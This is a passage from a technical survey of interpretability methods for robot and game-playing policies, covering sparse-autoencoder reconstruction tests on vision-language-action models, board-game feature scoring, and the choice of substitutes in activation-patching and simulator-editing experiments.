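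These explanations can all be partly true. Poor training seems the most likely main cause, since it could produce the observed share of dead features by itself. It is also the easiest to test, by adding a remedy, retraining the 24 SAEs and counting the dead features again. The other explanations would then have to account only for the features that remain dead.

### Scoring features against a known board

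Board games allow a more objective test of SAEs than inspection by hand, because researchers can compute the exact position at every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used this to score more than 500 SAEs each for chess and Othello. The underlying models have the architecture of a language model but were trained only on lists of moves, from 16 million human games for chess and 20 million random legal games for Othello. They predict the next move without being given the board position, and the Othello model did not learn to play well. They are therefore a comparison case, somewhere between language models and policies.

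Karvonen and colleagues listed properties such as "there is a knight on f3", 768 for chess and 128 for Othello, and scored each SAE in two ways. Coverage takes the single feature that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores of these features. Board reconstruction first picks out features that are at least 95% precise for some property on 1,000 games. On another 1,000 games, it then predicts that a property is present whenever one of its features fires, and calculates the F1 score of the resulting board. The best results were:

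| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, can read nearly all the information about the board from the activations. The SAEs recover most of this information, but seldom with one feature per property. For example, a feature may fire only when a knight is on f3 in one common arrangement of pieces. Such a feature is precise but misses most other positions with a knight on f3, so it adds little to coverage. Several such features together can still reconstruct the board well.

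The random-weight comparison is useful because an SAE finds some patterns in almost any activations, even those of an untrained network that merely passes on parts of its input, and inspection can easily miss this. For Othello, such a network gets a coverage of 0.27, about half the trained model's score. DuPlessie's study has no such comparison, though one would be easy to add. A game emulator also has to track the positions of the player and the ghosts, so researchers could score Ms. Pac-Man features in the same way.

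Known board positions can also be used to check the measures that score SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by the usual measures, but coverage and board reconstruction were higher for the larger ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of tests for SAEs on language models and found two whose scores fell as an SAE trained for longer. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin had to use synthetic activations to compare scores with true features. Board positions only partly solve this problem, because researchers choose which properties of the board to list, and a network may rely on others.

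### An SAE that also predicts actions

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, scored features against known concepts in a game-playing agent. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sorts nine objects into four buckets without knowing the rule, and learns only whether the game accepts each move. The study used two rules that assign each of four shapes to different buckets. For example, circles go into bucket 1 under one rule and bucket 0 under the other. One attempt is enough to identify the rule, so a perfect player guesses wrong on the first move in half the games and makes no further mistakes.

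The agent is a six-layer transformer whose tokens stand for board coordinates, object attributes, buckets and feedback, not words. Its weights stay fixed during the study, so it can adapt to the rule only by using the record of earlier moves in its input. In the episodes shown, it tries one rule and switches to the other after a rejection.

The SAE reads the agent's internal activations $h$ at the points where it chooses an object's coordinates and a bucket. Its loss has a third term:

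$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the agent's action logits, and $G$ is a linear map trained jointly with the SAE to predict them from the features $z$. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

The third term makes the SAE more likely to learn features that matter for the agent's choice, even when they account for little of the variance in the activations. Suppose that one direction decides between buckets 2 and 3 but accounts for only 0.5% of the variance. An ordinary SAE may well drop it, because doing so reduces the L1 penalty and barely increases the reconstruction error. The third term penalizes this omission, because without that direction the predicted logits are wrong.

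However, the added loss favours features that track actions, so finding such features is weaker evidence about how the agent organises its own activations. Tan and colleagues selected features that were at least 80% precise for a concept. When the concept was present, at least one of these features fired 78.5% of the time for the four shapes and 100% of the time for the four buckets. The added loss may have raised both figures. The chosen bucket is part of the action, which the SAE had learned to predict. The agent does not output shapes directly, but under either rule the correct bucket determines the shape. A second SAE with $\alpha = 0$ would show how much of the recall comes from the added loss, but the paper reports no such run. In VLAs, Jin and colleagues separate SAE training from feature evaluation by scoring features against events extracted from rollouts without the SAE.

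Combining features also makes recall look better than it is. When any of the features selected for a bucket fired, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time, although each feature was at least 80% precise on its own. For example, suppose 25 of 100 decisions are for bucket 2, and ten features each fire on eight of those 25 and on two other decisions. Together they can cover all 25, but if their errors fall on different decisions, they also fire on 20 wrong ones, so their combined precision is 25/45, or 56%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that combining features this way can hide redundancy.

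Some features are easier to interpret. One fires when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected for a first guess. Feature 8720 fires when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2. Both features respond to particular moves, and the scored concepts are shapes and buckets, so the study does not establish that any feature represents the rule. A feature that fired for all four shapes under one rule and for none under the other would be much stronger evidence.

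### Continuous controllers

There appears to be no published SAE study of a language-free continuous controller, such as one that makes a robot walk using only its joint readings. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found none on locomotion, humanoid or four-legged robots, standard simulated control tasks, or diffusion policies (which generate actions from noise), though one may have been published elsewhere.

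The nearest case is a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum but does not control it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) trained an SAE with 64 features on the network's single layer of 16 neurons, to test whether the network represents a quantity that stays constant as the pendulum swings (a conserved quantity). The SAE reconstructed the layer's activations essentially perfectly. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.84 with the conserved quantity, and removing it disturbed the network's prediction of that quantity about seven times as much as removing a random feature. The effect was still small, because the information was spread over many features.

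Of the 64 features, 58 were active, even though an ideal pendulum's state consists of only an angle and a speed. A simple system therefore does not by itself leave most of an SAE's features dead, at least with the L1 penalty used here. The example also shows that an SAE can reconstruct continuous quantities almost perfectly without giving each one its own feature. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds are also continuous, but whether an SAE would spread them across features in this way is unknown.

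## Whether a robot still works when reconstructed activations replace its own

An SAE can explain nearly all the variance in a layer's activations and still lose information the robot needs. To check for this, researchers replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction on every forward pass and count how many rollouts succeed. If the success rate stays close to the unmodified policy's, the SAE's features carry enough information for the task; if it falls much lower, the SAE left out something that mattered.

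Jin and colleagues ran this test on two VLAs, and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports it for five. Both studies used four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, and every policy given this test takes a written instruction. The second study also covers ACT, which takes no language input, but includes no SAEs for it, so these results do not show how a language-free policy would perform.

### Success by layer

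Jin and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer and suite, and ran ten rollouts per task with each one. The table shows averages over the four suites. The numbers of live features are approximate, calculated from the percentages they report.

| Policy and layer | Neurons | Live features | Variance explained | Success under reconstruction | Unmodified success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
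| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 4,096 | 30,800 | 0.911 | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 4,096 | 1,100 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 4,096 | 2,600 | 0.995 | 34.8% | 68.0% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 0 | 2,048 | 2,050 | 0.982 | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 5 | 2,048 | 2,050 | 0.987 | 96.5% | 96.8% |
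| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 2,048 | 2,050 | 0.963 | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 16 | 2,048 | 2,050 | 0.996 | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 1,024 | 420 | 0.997 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 1,024 | 150 | 0.997 | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 1,024 | 870 | 0.984 | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 1,024 | 990 | 0.959 | 97.2% | 96.4% |

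Variance explained does not predict whether rollouts succeed here. The square root of the unexplained share gives the typical size of the reconstruction error, relative to the activations' typical distance from their mean. This error is about 3% at layer 16 of OpenVLA, where no rollout succeeded, and about 20% at layer 17 of π0.5's action expert, where nearly all did.

OpenVLA's poor result was consistent across three SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained from different random initializations on one suite, LIBERO-Goal, so an unlucky training run does not explain it. At OpenVLA's layer 31, success under reconstruction averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, against 76% for the unmodified policy on the same starting positions. At layer 17 of the action expert, success was 98% both with and without reconstruction.

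OpenVLA's SAE features also contain less information than the original activations about whether a rollout will succeed. Jin and colleagues averaged activations over each rollout and trained a simple classifier to predict success from them. On LIBERO-Spatial, its balanced accuracy (50% is chance) was 97.6% with the original activations and 79.4% with the SAE features. On LIBERO-Object, the two figures were much closer, at 94.2% and 92.6%.

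The results for π0.5's vision-language model need two qualifications. First, the model's input includes positions that the policy ignores, which are those for a camera that LIBERO does not have and the padding after the instruction. Without these positions, average variance explained ranges from 0.852 to 0.995 across the layers, instead of 0.963 to 0.996. Second, the test becomes easier in later layers. The action expert receives values that each of the vision-language model's 18 layers computes from its input, so replacing the output of layer 16 changes only what the expert receives from layer 17. Replacing the output of layer 17 would change nothing, which is why Jin and colleagues left that layer out. The 96.5% at layer 0 is therefore stronger evidence than the 95.8% at layer 16.

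### Discrete action tokens

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two policies to their outputs. In OpenVLA, an error in an early layer can change which of the 256 bins has the highest score, and each of an action's seven tokens is an input for predicting the next. The errors then affect the observations that follow. Layer 31 is the last layer, so errors introduced there can grow the least.

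Small errors of this kind can add up quickly. If each token had a 1% chance of being badly wrong, about 7% of actions would contain a bad token, and a rollout of 100 actions would contain about seven such actions. But a shift to the next bin is minor, changing the command by only 1/256 of its range (0.4%), so the explanation works only if the reconstruction sometimes moves the choice to a distant bin. Researchers could check this by measuring how far the chosen bin moves on recorded observations.

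Most failed rollouts ended in the stall described earlier. OpenVLA always takes the highest-scoring bin, so an unchanged image leads to the same action every time. π0.5 is less likely to get stuck this way because it starts each chunk from fresh random noise and commits to several actions at once. A simple experiment would be to nudge OpenVLA's arm whenever it stalls. If the robot then finished its task, the SAE would have lost much less information than a 0% success rate suggests.

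OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous values, is a closer comparison to the original OpenVLA than π0.5 is, because it has the same 7-billion-parameter language model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that SAEs on the original OpenVLA explained 87–96% of the variance, yet no rollout succeeded when reconstructions replaced the activations at any layer except the last. SAEs on OpenVLA-OFT explained about as much of the variance, roughly 93%, but the success rate under reconstruction averaged 80.1% over all 32 layers, compared with 95.4% for the unmodified policy.

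The comparison supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the action representation determines whether SAEs can be used at all, because OpenVLA-OFT differs from OpenVLA in more than its continuous outputs. It also generates all its action values in one forward pass instead of token by token, and it outputs eight actions at a time. Rounding OpenVLA-OFT's outputs to 256 bins would isolate the effect of the bins. I expect this to do little damage, since rounding moves a value by at most half a bin. That would leave token-by-token generation or the stall as the more likely cause of the difference. Reconstructing a layer closer to the output does not always work better. In OpenVLA only the last layer works at all, but in OpenVLA-OFT success under reconstruction declines after layer 20.

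### How many features the SAEs use

Jin and colleagues' simulation SAEs for π0.5 have only one feature per neuron, which is too few to separate all the quantities in a layer with superposition. But an SAE can still reconstruct such a layer well with features that each combine several quantities, so the policy's success with reconstructed activations isn't evidence for or against superposition.

OpenVLA's SAEs have eight features per neuron, but most are dead. At layers 16, 24 and 31, the SAE has fewer live features than the layer has neurons. Only the layer 0 SAE has more live features than neurons, and no rollout succeeded with its reconstructed activations. None of the successful reconstructions in the table therefore comes from an SAE with more live features than neurons.

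Layer 5 of the action expert is an extreme case. About 150 features are alive and 64 are active at a time, so the average live feature is active 42% of the time, whereas SAEs are supposed to find rare, specific features. The SAEs' reconstructions fit into about 150 of the 1,024 dimensions, and the robot still succeeds 95.8% of the time. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance and involves no sparsity, might do just as well with 150 dimensions. If it did, the result would show that the policy needs few directions for these tasks, but it wouldn't show anything specific to SAE features.

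For their real-robot experiments, Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 features, or eight per neuron, on the same action expert, but they report no reconstruction test for these. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* tests wider SAEs on π0.5, with four or eight features per neuron. Over all 18 layers of the action expert, success averaged 81.3% under reconstruction, against 89.9% unmodified. The loss is larger than Jin and colleagues found, but the studies also used different training recipes and data, so we can't attribute the difference to width.

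The robot's success rate clearly depends on the number of active features. The same paper varies this number at layers 5 and 11 of the action expert, with 30 rollouts for each suite and layer. Across these rollouts, the robot succeeds 45% of the time with 32 active features, compared with 88% unmodified, and 85% of the time with 128 active features, compared with 86% unmodified. A shorter list of active features is easier for a person to read, but 32 features are too few to preserve the robot's performance.

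However, the small number of active features cannot by itself explain OpenVLA's failure. The OpenVLA-OFT SAEs also keep 64 features active in a layer of 4,096 neurons, and most rollouts with their reconstructions succeed.

### One reconstruction per action or one for the whole chunk

π0.5's action expert has 50 positions, one for each action in the chunk. A per-token SAE encodes and reconstructs the activation at each position separately. An averaged SAE takes the mean of the 50 activations, encodes it once and writes the same reconstruction into every position. This gives one list of features per chunk instead of 50, which is convenient for anyone trying to match features to what the robot is doing.

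*Not All Features Are Created Equal* compares the two on five VLAs. X-VLA is a policy of about 1 billion parameters designed for different types of robot, SmolVLA is a smaller one with 450 million, and GR00T N1.5 is an earlier version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. The figures are averages over layers and suites:

| Policy | Unmodified success rate | Per-token SAE | Averaged SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
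| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action generator | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The paper attributes the collapse of π0.5 to a loss of phase, meaning how far along the movement is. If a chunk should lower the hand by 1 cm per step for 25 steps and then raise it back at the same speed, the average command is no movement. Averaging activations differs from averaging commands, but at the last layer it has a similar effect, because identical activations produce identical outputs at every position.

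Averaging probably causes another problem in π0.5. Each position starts from its own random noise, which the action expert has to remove step by step. Averaging gives every position the same activation, so later layers no longer have the information they need to remove each position's noise correctly. The paper's appendix describes a similar failure to remove noise when the researchers overwrote the action expert's activations on a physical robot, but does not connect it to the averaged SAEs. Averaging over groups of five neighbouring positions would separate the two explanations, because it would mostly preserve the phase but still lose the individual noise values.

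OpenVLA-OFT doesn't start from noise, yet its SAEs on averaged activations also fail. But its chunk covers only eight actions, which is short for a movement with several phases. Each action also has seven tokens, so averaging mixes information about position, rotation and the gripper. This mixing may do more damage than the loss of phase.

The paper reports variance explained above 0.95 for the averaged SAEs on π0.5, but this metric again does not reveal the problem. These SAEs learn to reconstruct the average, so the score does not measure the differences between positions that averaging removed.

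The collapse occurs at more than one setting. Across runs with 32 and 128 active features, 13 of 480 rollouts succeeded with averaged SAEs and 314 with per-token SAEs. An earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* gave the drop for π0.5 as 94% to 3%, which appears to combine the unmodified success rate on one suite with the averaged result over all four. The current figures, 89.9% and 3.3%, both cover the same four suites and support the same conclusion.

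When averaged SAEs reconstructed the activations of π0.5's vision-language model on LIBERO-Object, every rollout failed at layers 0 to 12, but 60–85% succeeded at layers 14 to 17. The paper suggests this is because late activations vary little between positions. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference, based on Jin and colleagues' observation about layer 17, is that late replacements barely reach the action expert.

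The near-equal results for SmolVLA also have a mundane explanation in where the SAE is applied. In the other policies, the SAE replaces a layer's full output. In SmolVLA, it replaces only what the layer's feed-forward block adds to that output. The rest bypasses the SAE, so each position keeps much of its own activation even when the SAE averages across positions. Jin and colleagues also found that replacing only the feed-forward block's output did less harm in OpenVLA. At layer 31 on LIBERO-Spatial, the success rate was 83% with the feed-forward output replaced and 67% with the full output replaced.

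### Replacement and residual write-back

There are two common ways to write an SAE's output back into a policy. Let $h$ be the original activation, $z$ its features, $z'$ the features after an edit (such as setting one to zero) and $D$ the decoder. Replacement and residual write-back give

$$h'_{\text{replace}} = D(z'), \qquad h'_{\text{residual}} = h + D(z') - D(z)$$

Suppose the activation along some direction is 10, the SAE reconstructs 8, and one feature contributes 3 of that 8. If the feature is set to zero, replacement gives 5 and residual write-back gives 7. Residual write-back is better for testing a single feature because the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. Both studies use it for that purpose.

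The formula cannot be used to test whether the SAE is faithful, because without an edit, $z' = z$ and it returns the original activation $h$. The policy then performs exactly as it would unmodified, even if the SAE has random weights. Testing reconstruction therefore requires replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, as Jin and colleagues did for the results by layer.

An appendix to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that switching the averaged SAEs from replacement to residual write-back raised the success rate from 0.0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100.0% on X-VLA. Each figure comes from a single test condition, and the appendix gives no result for π0.5. If the researchers used the formula above without an edit, these gains are automatic and are not evidence about the SAEs.

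Two details suggest that they used something other than the formula above. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was only 73.3%, well below its usual 95.4%, which an unchanged policy should have matched. They also report in the appendix that per-token results are the same with either method. That could not be true under the formula, because per-token replacement lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 80.1%, while the residual version without an edit would not lower it at all.

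A different formula would fit both details. Let $h_i$ be the activation at position $i$, $\bar{h}$ the average over positions and $\hat{\bar{h}}$ the SAE's reconstruction of that average:

$$h'_i = h_i + \hat{\bar{h}} - \bar{h}$$

This formula swaps in the reconstructed average but keeps each position's difference from it. For a per-token SAE, the average is the activation itself, so the formula reduces to replacement, as the appendix states. The formula is a guess, since the appendix describes the method only in words. If it is right, the results test whether the SAE captures the average well enough, but they do not test the differences between positions, because those never pass through the SAE.

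The averaged results for X-VLA and GR00T in the table are also in doubt, because the paper is inconsistent about the write-back method. According to the introduction, these two policies tolerate averaging as long as the reconstruction is written back as a residual. According to a later section, all the averaged results use replacement. Under replacement, the appendix's single conditions gave 3.3% and 2.0%, while the table has 80.4% and 82.6%. A single condition can differ a lot from an average over layers, but the simplest explanation is that the table's figures for these two policies used the residual method. In that case, they are not comparable with the per-token figures beside them, and the claim that X-VLA works better with averaged SAEs is unsupported. The results for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT are safer because the averaged SAEs failed on those policies.

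Another experiment in the paper supports using per-token SAEs for X-VLA's language input. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, then added back the difference the real instruction would have made to the activations. The robot completed the chosen task in 50 of 90 rollouts. When they first passed the activations through a per-token SAE, it completed 54. When they applied an averaged SAE to the averaged difference, it completed 2, about the same as with a random change of equal size.

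### Making adjacent codes similar

Between these two extremes, an SAE could encode each position separately but learn features that change smoothly over time. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* tests this by adapting a method from language models. It adds a contrastive term to the SAE's loss, which rewards the SAE for making the features at one timestep more similar to those at the previous timestep than to those from other examples:

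$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction loss} - \alpha \log \frac{e^{\cos(z_t,\,z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z_t,\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, and $j$ runs over the examples in the training batch, including the correct one. The full loss adds the same term in the other direction, from the previous timestep to the current one. The researchers used $\alpha = 1$ throughout.

As intended, the term raised the cosine similarity between adjacent timesteps, from 0.857 to 0.997 in the layer the researchers examined. But every policy succeeded less often when reconstructed activations replaced its own. The reconstruction errors below are scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always returning the mean.

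| Policy | Success, per-token | Success, with contrastive term | Error, per-token | Error, with contrastive term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 80.0% | 76.2% | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| π0.5 | 81.3% | 71.5% | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| X-VLA | 50.6% | 23.5% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 35.1% | 0.002 | 0.108 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.1% | 46.2% | 0.072 | 0.342 |

The paper again explains the result as a loss of phase. Adjacent timesteps already share most of their active features, so the SAE can satisfy the new term by giving each shared feature nearly the same strength at both timesteps. If the policy tracks its progress through small changes in strength, the reconstruction no longer contains them.

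Reconstruction error may account for much of the drop instead. SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT had the largest drops in success, and their reconstruction errors also grew the most. OpenVLA-OFT had only about 26,000 training pairs per layer, compared with at least 100,000 for the other models. Its adjacent similarity rose only to 0.717, so near-identical features can't explain its 34-point drop. GR00T is the most informative case because its similarity reached about 0.997 without an increase in reconstruction error, and it lost only 4 points. A smaller $\alpha$ might give smoother features with little downside, but the researchers did not try one.

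## Choosing what to substitute in a patching experiment

The measured effect of a patch depends on which value the experimenter writes over the original activation. Let $h$ be the activation in the recipient run, $\tilde{h}$ the substitute, and $m$ a number that summarises the policy's output, such as a sideways command. The patching effect is

$$\Delta(\tilde{h}) = m(h \leftarrow \tilde{h}) - m(h)$$

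If everything after the activation is linear, so that $m(h) = w \cdot h + c$, the effect of patching is $\Delta = w \cdot (\tilde{h} - h)$. It depends on the difference between the substitute $\tilde{h}$ and the original activation $h$, so a different substitute can make it larger, smaller or opposite in sign.

Experiments on policies use the substitutes that Ferrando and colleagues list for language models, and a few more specific ones.

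- Zero: the experimenter sets the activation to zero, to test whether the policy still works without it.
- Dataset mean: the substitute is the average activation over many recorded observations. This removes whatever distinguishes the current observation from the others and keeps what they share.
- Added noise: the experimenter adds random numbers to the input or to the activation itself, to test how precise the activation has to be.
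- A random other run: the donor is any other rollout of the same policy. This tests whether the policy depends on the activation fitting the current situation.
- A paired scene: the donor scene differs from the recipient scene in one object. This tests whether the activation carries information about that difference.
- An empty instruction: the donor run has the same images and joint readings but no text, to test whether the activation depends on the instruction.
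- A random direction of equal size: the experimenter measures how far another patch moved the activation, then moves it equally far in a random direction. This tests whether the other patch did more than any disturbance of that size would.

### A policy that passes an obstacle on either side

Suppose a language-free policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. One activation, $h$, in a layer of 512 determines the side. It is 1 when the robot goes left and 3 when it goes right. The sideways command is $m = 0.3(h - 2)$, which is −0.3 for left and +0.3 for right. In the recipient run, the robot is going left.

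| Substitute | New activation | Sideways command | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Dataset mean | 2 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Added noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 1 ± 0.5 | −0.3 ± 0.15 | 0 on average |
| Random other run | 1 or 3 | −0.3 or +0.3 | 0 or +0.6 |
| Paired scene with the left side blocked | 3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Random direction, same size as the paired-scene patch | about 1 ± 0.09 | about −0.3 ± 0.03 | 0 on average |

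Replacing the activation with its mean makes the robot drive straight into the obstacle, which the unmodified policy never does. The robot avoids the obstacle with either value that the activation naturally takes, so the activation only determines which side it passes on. Substituting the activation from a random other run would have shown this, but a researcher who saw only the crash might conclude that the policy needs the activation to avoid obstacles.

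Substituting zero for the activation makes the robot swerve twice as far to the left as it ever does on its own. If the activation had taken the values −1 and +1, with $m = 0.3h$, zero would have equaled the mean and made the robot crash. The effect of substituting zero therefore depends on where zero lies relative to the activation's usual values.

Averaged over many donors, substituting activations from random other runs has an effect of +0.3, the same as substituting the mean. The two always match when the readout is linear, so reporting only the average effect hides the difference between a robot that changes sides and one that crashes. In a closed loop, researchers should also keep the same donor for the whole approach. With a new random donor at every step, left and right commands would largely cancel out, and the robot could still hit the obstacle.

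A random direction usually has little effect because it spreads the change over many activations, only a few of which matter. With 512 activations, a change of length 2 typically moves each one by only $2/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.09$. A patch can therefore fairly easily have a larger effect than a random change of the same length. A stricter control is the difference between two unrelated natural activation vectors, rescaled to the same length as the patch.

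A random-direction control would help interpret an experiment on OpenVLA, a policy that takes language instructions. *STAGE* (2026) patched layer 16 in 100 examples, using activations from donor runs with a different target object. The original and donor actions were 1.290 apart on average, and the patch moved the action by an average of 1.135. This is a large change, but only 37% of the patched actions moved towards the donor's action, and the average distance to it rose to 1.344. *STAGE* presents the experiment as preliminary and interprets it as weak transfer from the layer to the action. If a random direction of equal size moved the action just as far, the 1.135 change would not be evidence of an effect specific to the target object.

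### Inputs and activations unlike those in training

Blurring or masking part of a camera image usually gives an image unlike any in the policy's training data, whereas replacing "Rome" with "Paris" in a text prompt gives another ordinary sentence. The policy may then respond to the blur or mask itself, and researchers can't easily separate that response from the effect of hiding the object.

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate how strongly each image region influences π0.5, a policy that takes language instructions, by blurring random sets of regions and measuring the squared change in the predicted action. Their theoretical definition instead replaces a region's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) with the average embedding. They argue that this keeps the input realistic and avoids the unnatural values that substituting zero produces.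 This need not work, because the average of two natural activations can be one that never occurs, as in the obstacle example.

The policy succeeded less often when more of the regions where blurring had the most influence lay in irrelevant background, with a correlation of −0.77 at the best of five cutoffs. Blurring may therefore be good enough to compare tasks, even if the effect of blurring a single object, such as a cup, is hard to interpret.

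Substituting joint readings can also produce an impossible combination, even when each reading is normal by itself. Suppose a robot's shoulder is 40 cm above a table, its upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long, and its sensors report each part's angle below the horizontal. In one run, the upper arm points straight down and the forearm is level, so the hand is 10 cm above the table. In another, the upper arm is level and the forearm points straight down, so the hand is at the same height. If an experimenter combines the upper arm's reading from the first run with the forearm's from the second, the readings describe an arm pointing straight down with its hand 20 cm below the tabletop.

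The same thing can happen inside the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves it for a simple case, in which the natural activations for some category fill a ball of radius $r$. Let $u$ and $v$ be the deviations of two natural activations from the centre. With two neurons, taking the first value from $u$ and the second from $v$ gives a point outside the ball whenever

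$$u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$$

For example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both lie within a radius of 1 of the origin, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies about 1.27 from the origin. Copying a donor's whole layer avoids such mixtures within the layer, although the copied activations may still be inconsistent with those that bypass the layer.

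Researchers can check whether a patched activation is unusual. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text, fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to a component's natural activations. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to the natural variation in each direction:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)}$$

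By default, it flags a patched activation $a$ if $D$ exceeds 2. It treats the deviation as harmless if the patch changes the output by less than 10% of the original difference between the two responses being compared. Otherwise, it treats the deviation as a possible source of spurious results.

This check needs two changes before it is used on a policy. For a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, natural activations typically lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. In a layer of 512 neurons, that is about 23, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them. The threshold should instead come from natural activations that were not used to fit the distribution. The check would also always pass the dataset mean, because its distance is zero, even in the obstacle example, where it makes the robot crash. Measuring the distance to the nearest natural activations would catch that case.

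### Editing the simulator's state

Editing a simulator's state avoids blurred images and impossible postures, because the simulator renders a matching observation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used this method to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about game-playing agents based on such maps, only three of which had further experimental evidence. They then tested three explanations of their own on language-free Atari agents, using ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets experimenters set the game's state.

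In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight a tunnel through the wall, which fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and tunnel sideways. If the explanation were right, the highlight should have followed the tunnel at about the same strength, but it weakened when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The saliency apparently depended on the tunnel's position, and recordings of normal play do not separate the effect of its position from the effect of its presence.

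The other two explanations concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Saliency maps often highlight the displayed score. The researchers changed the score in four ways, for example by fixing it at one value or resetting it to zero at random intervals. These changes reduced the agent's reward to varying degrees but barely affected the highlight on the score. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more strongly when they were near the player, but moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. Atrey and colleagues conclude that researchers can use saliency maps to form hypotheses about an agent but need experiments to test them.

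One risk is a "fat-hand" edit, which changes more than the experimenter intended. For example, teleporting the player changes its distance to every enemy. Moving a cup on a table similarly changes its distance to every other object, and may hide one of them from the camera.

Comparing several edits can separate some of these changes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* does this for three VLAs, all with language. Suppose that the recipient scene has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The study uses three kinds of donor run:

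- A: the objects swap places and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is still on the left.
- B: the scene stays the same and the instruction asks for the banana.
- C: the objects swap places and the instruction still asks for the apple.

What the arm does after the patch depends on what the activation carries:

| Information in the patched activation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
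| Which object to pick up | goes right | goes right | stays left |
| Where the target is | stays left | goes right | goes right |
| Where each object is | goes right | stays left | goes right |

No single comparison is enough to distinguish the three. In all three VLAs, type A patches to the connections from the vision-language model to the action expert moved the trajectory at most 2.2% of the way towards the other object. Type B and C patches had large effects at a few of these connections, which suggests that those connections carry the target's location. By contrast, type A patches to the noun in the vision-language model's early layers redirected the arm, as expected if the activations there represent the requested object.

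The choice of donor instruction matters too. Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to an empty instruction, but only weakly when the noun named an object absent from the scene. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object changed the estimated effect about as little as using a synonym did. This doesn't show that these policies ignore nouns, since π0.5 is also one of the three VLAs whose arm went to another visible object when the instruction named it. When the named object is absent, a policy may fall back on the task that the scene suggests. Empty instructions have a different weakness. They may be as unfamiliar to the policy as a blurred image, because robot demonstrations usually come with text.

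A simulator edit can produce a scene that is physically possible but unlike anything the policy was trained on. If a bowl stood on the left in every demonstration, moving it to the right is the only way to separate the effect of the bowl from the effect of its position, but the policy may respond mainly to the novelty. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated edits do not work well on agents with memory, because the agents can remember the earlier states. A real robot has no simulator state to edit, so researchers have to rearrange the objects by hand or build a simulated copy of the scene.

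### Matching runs by phase

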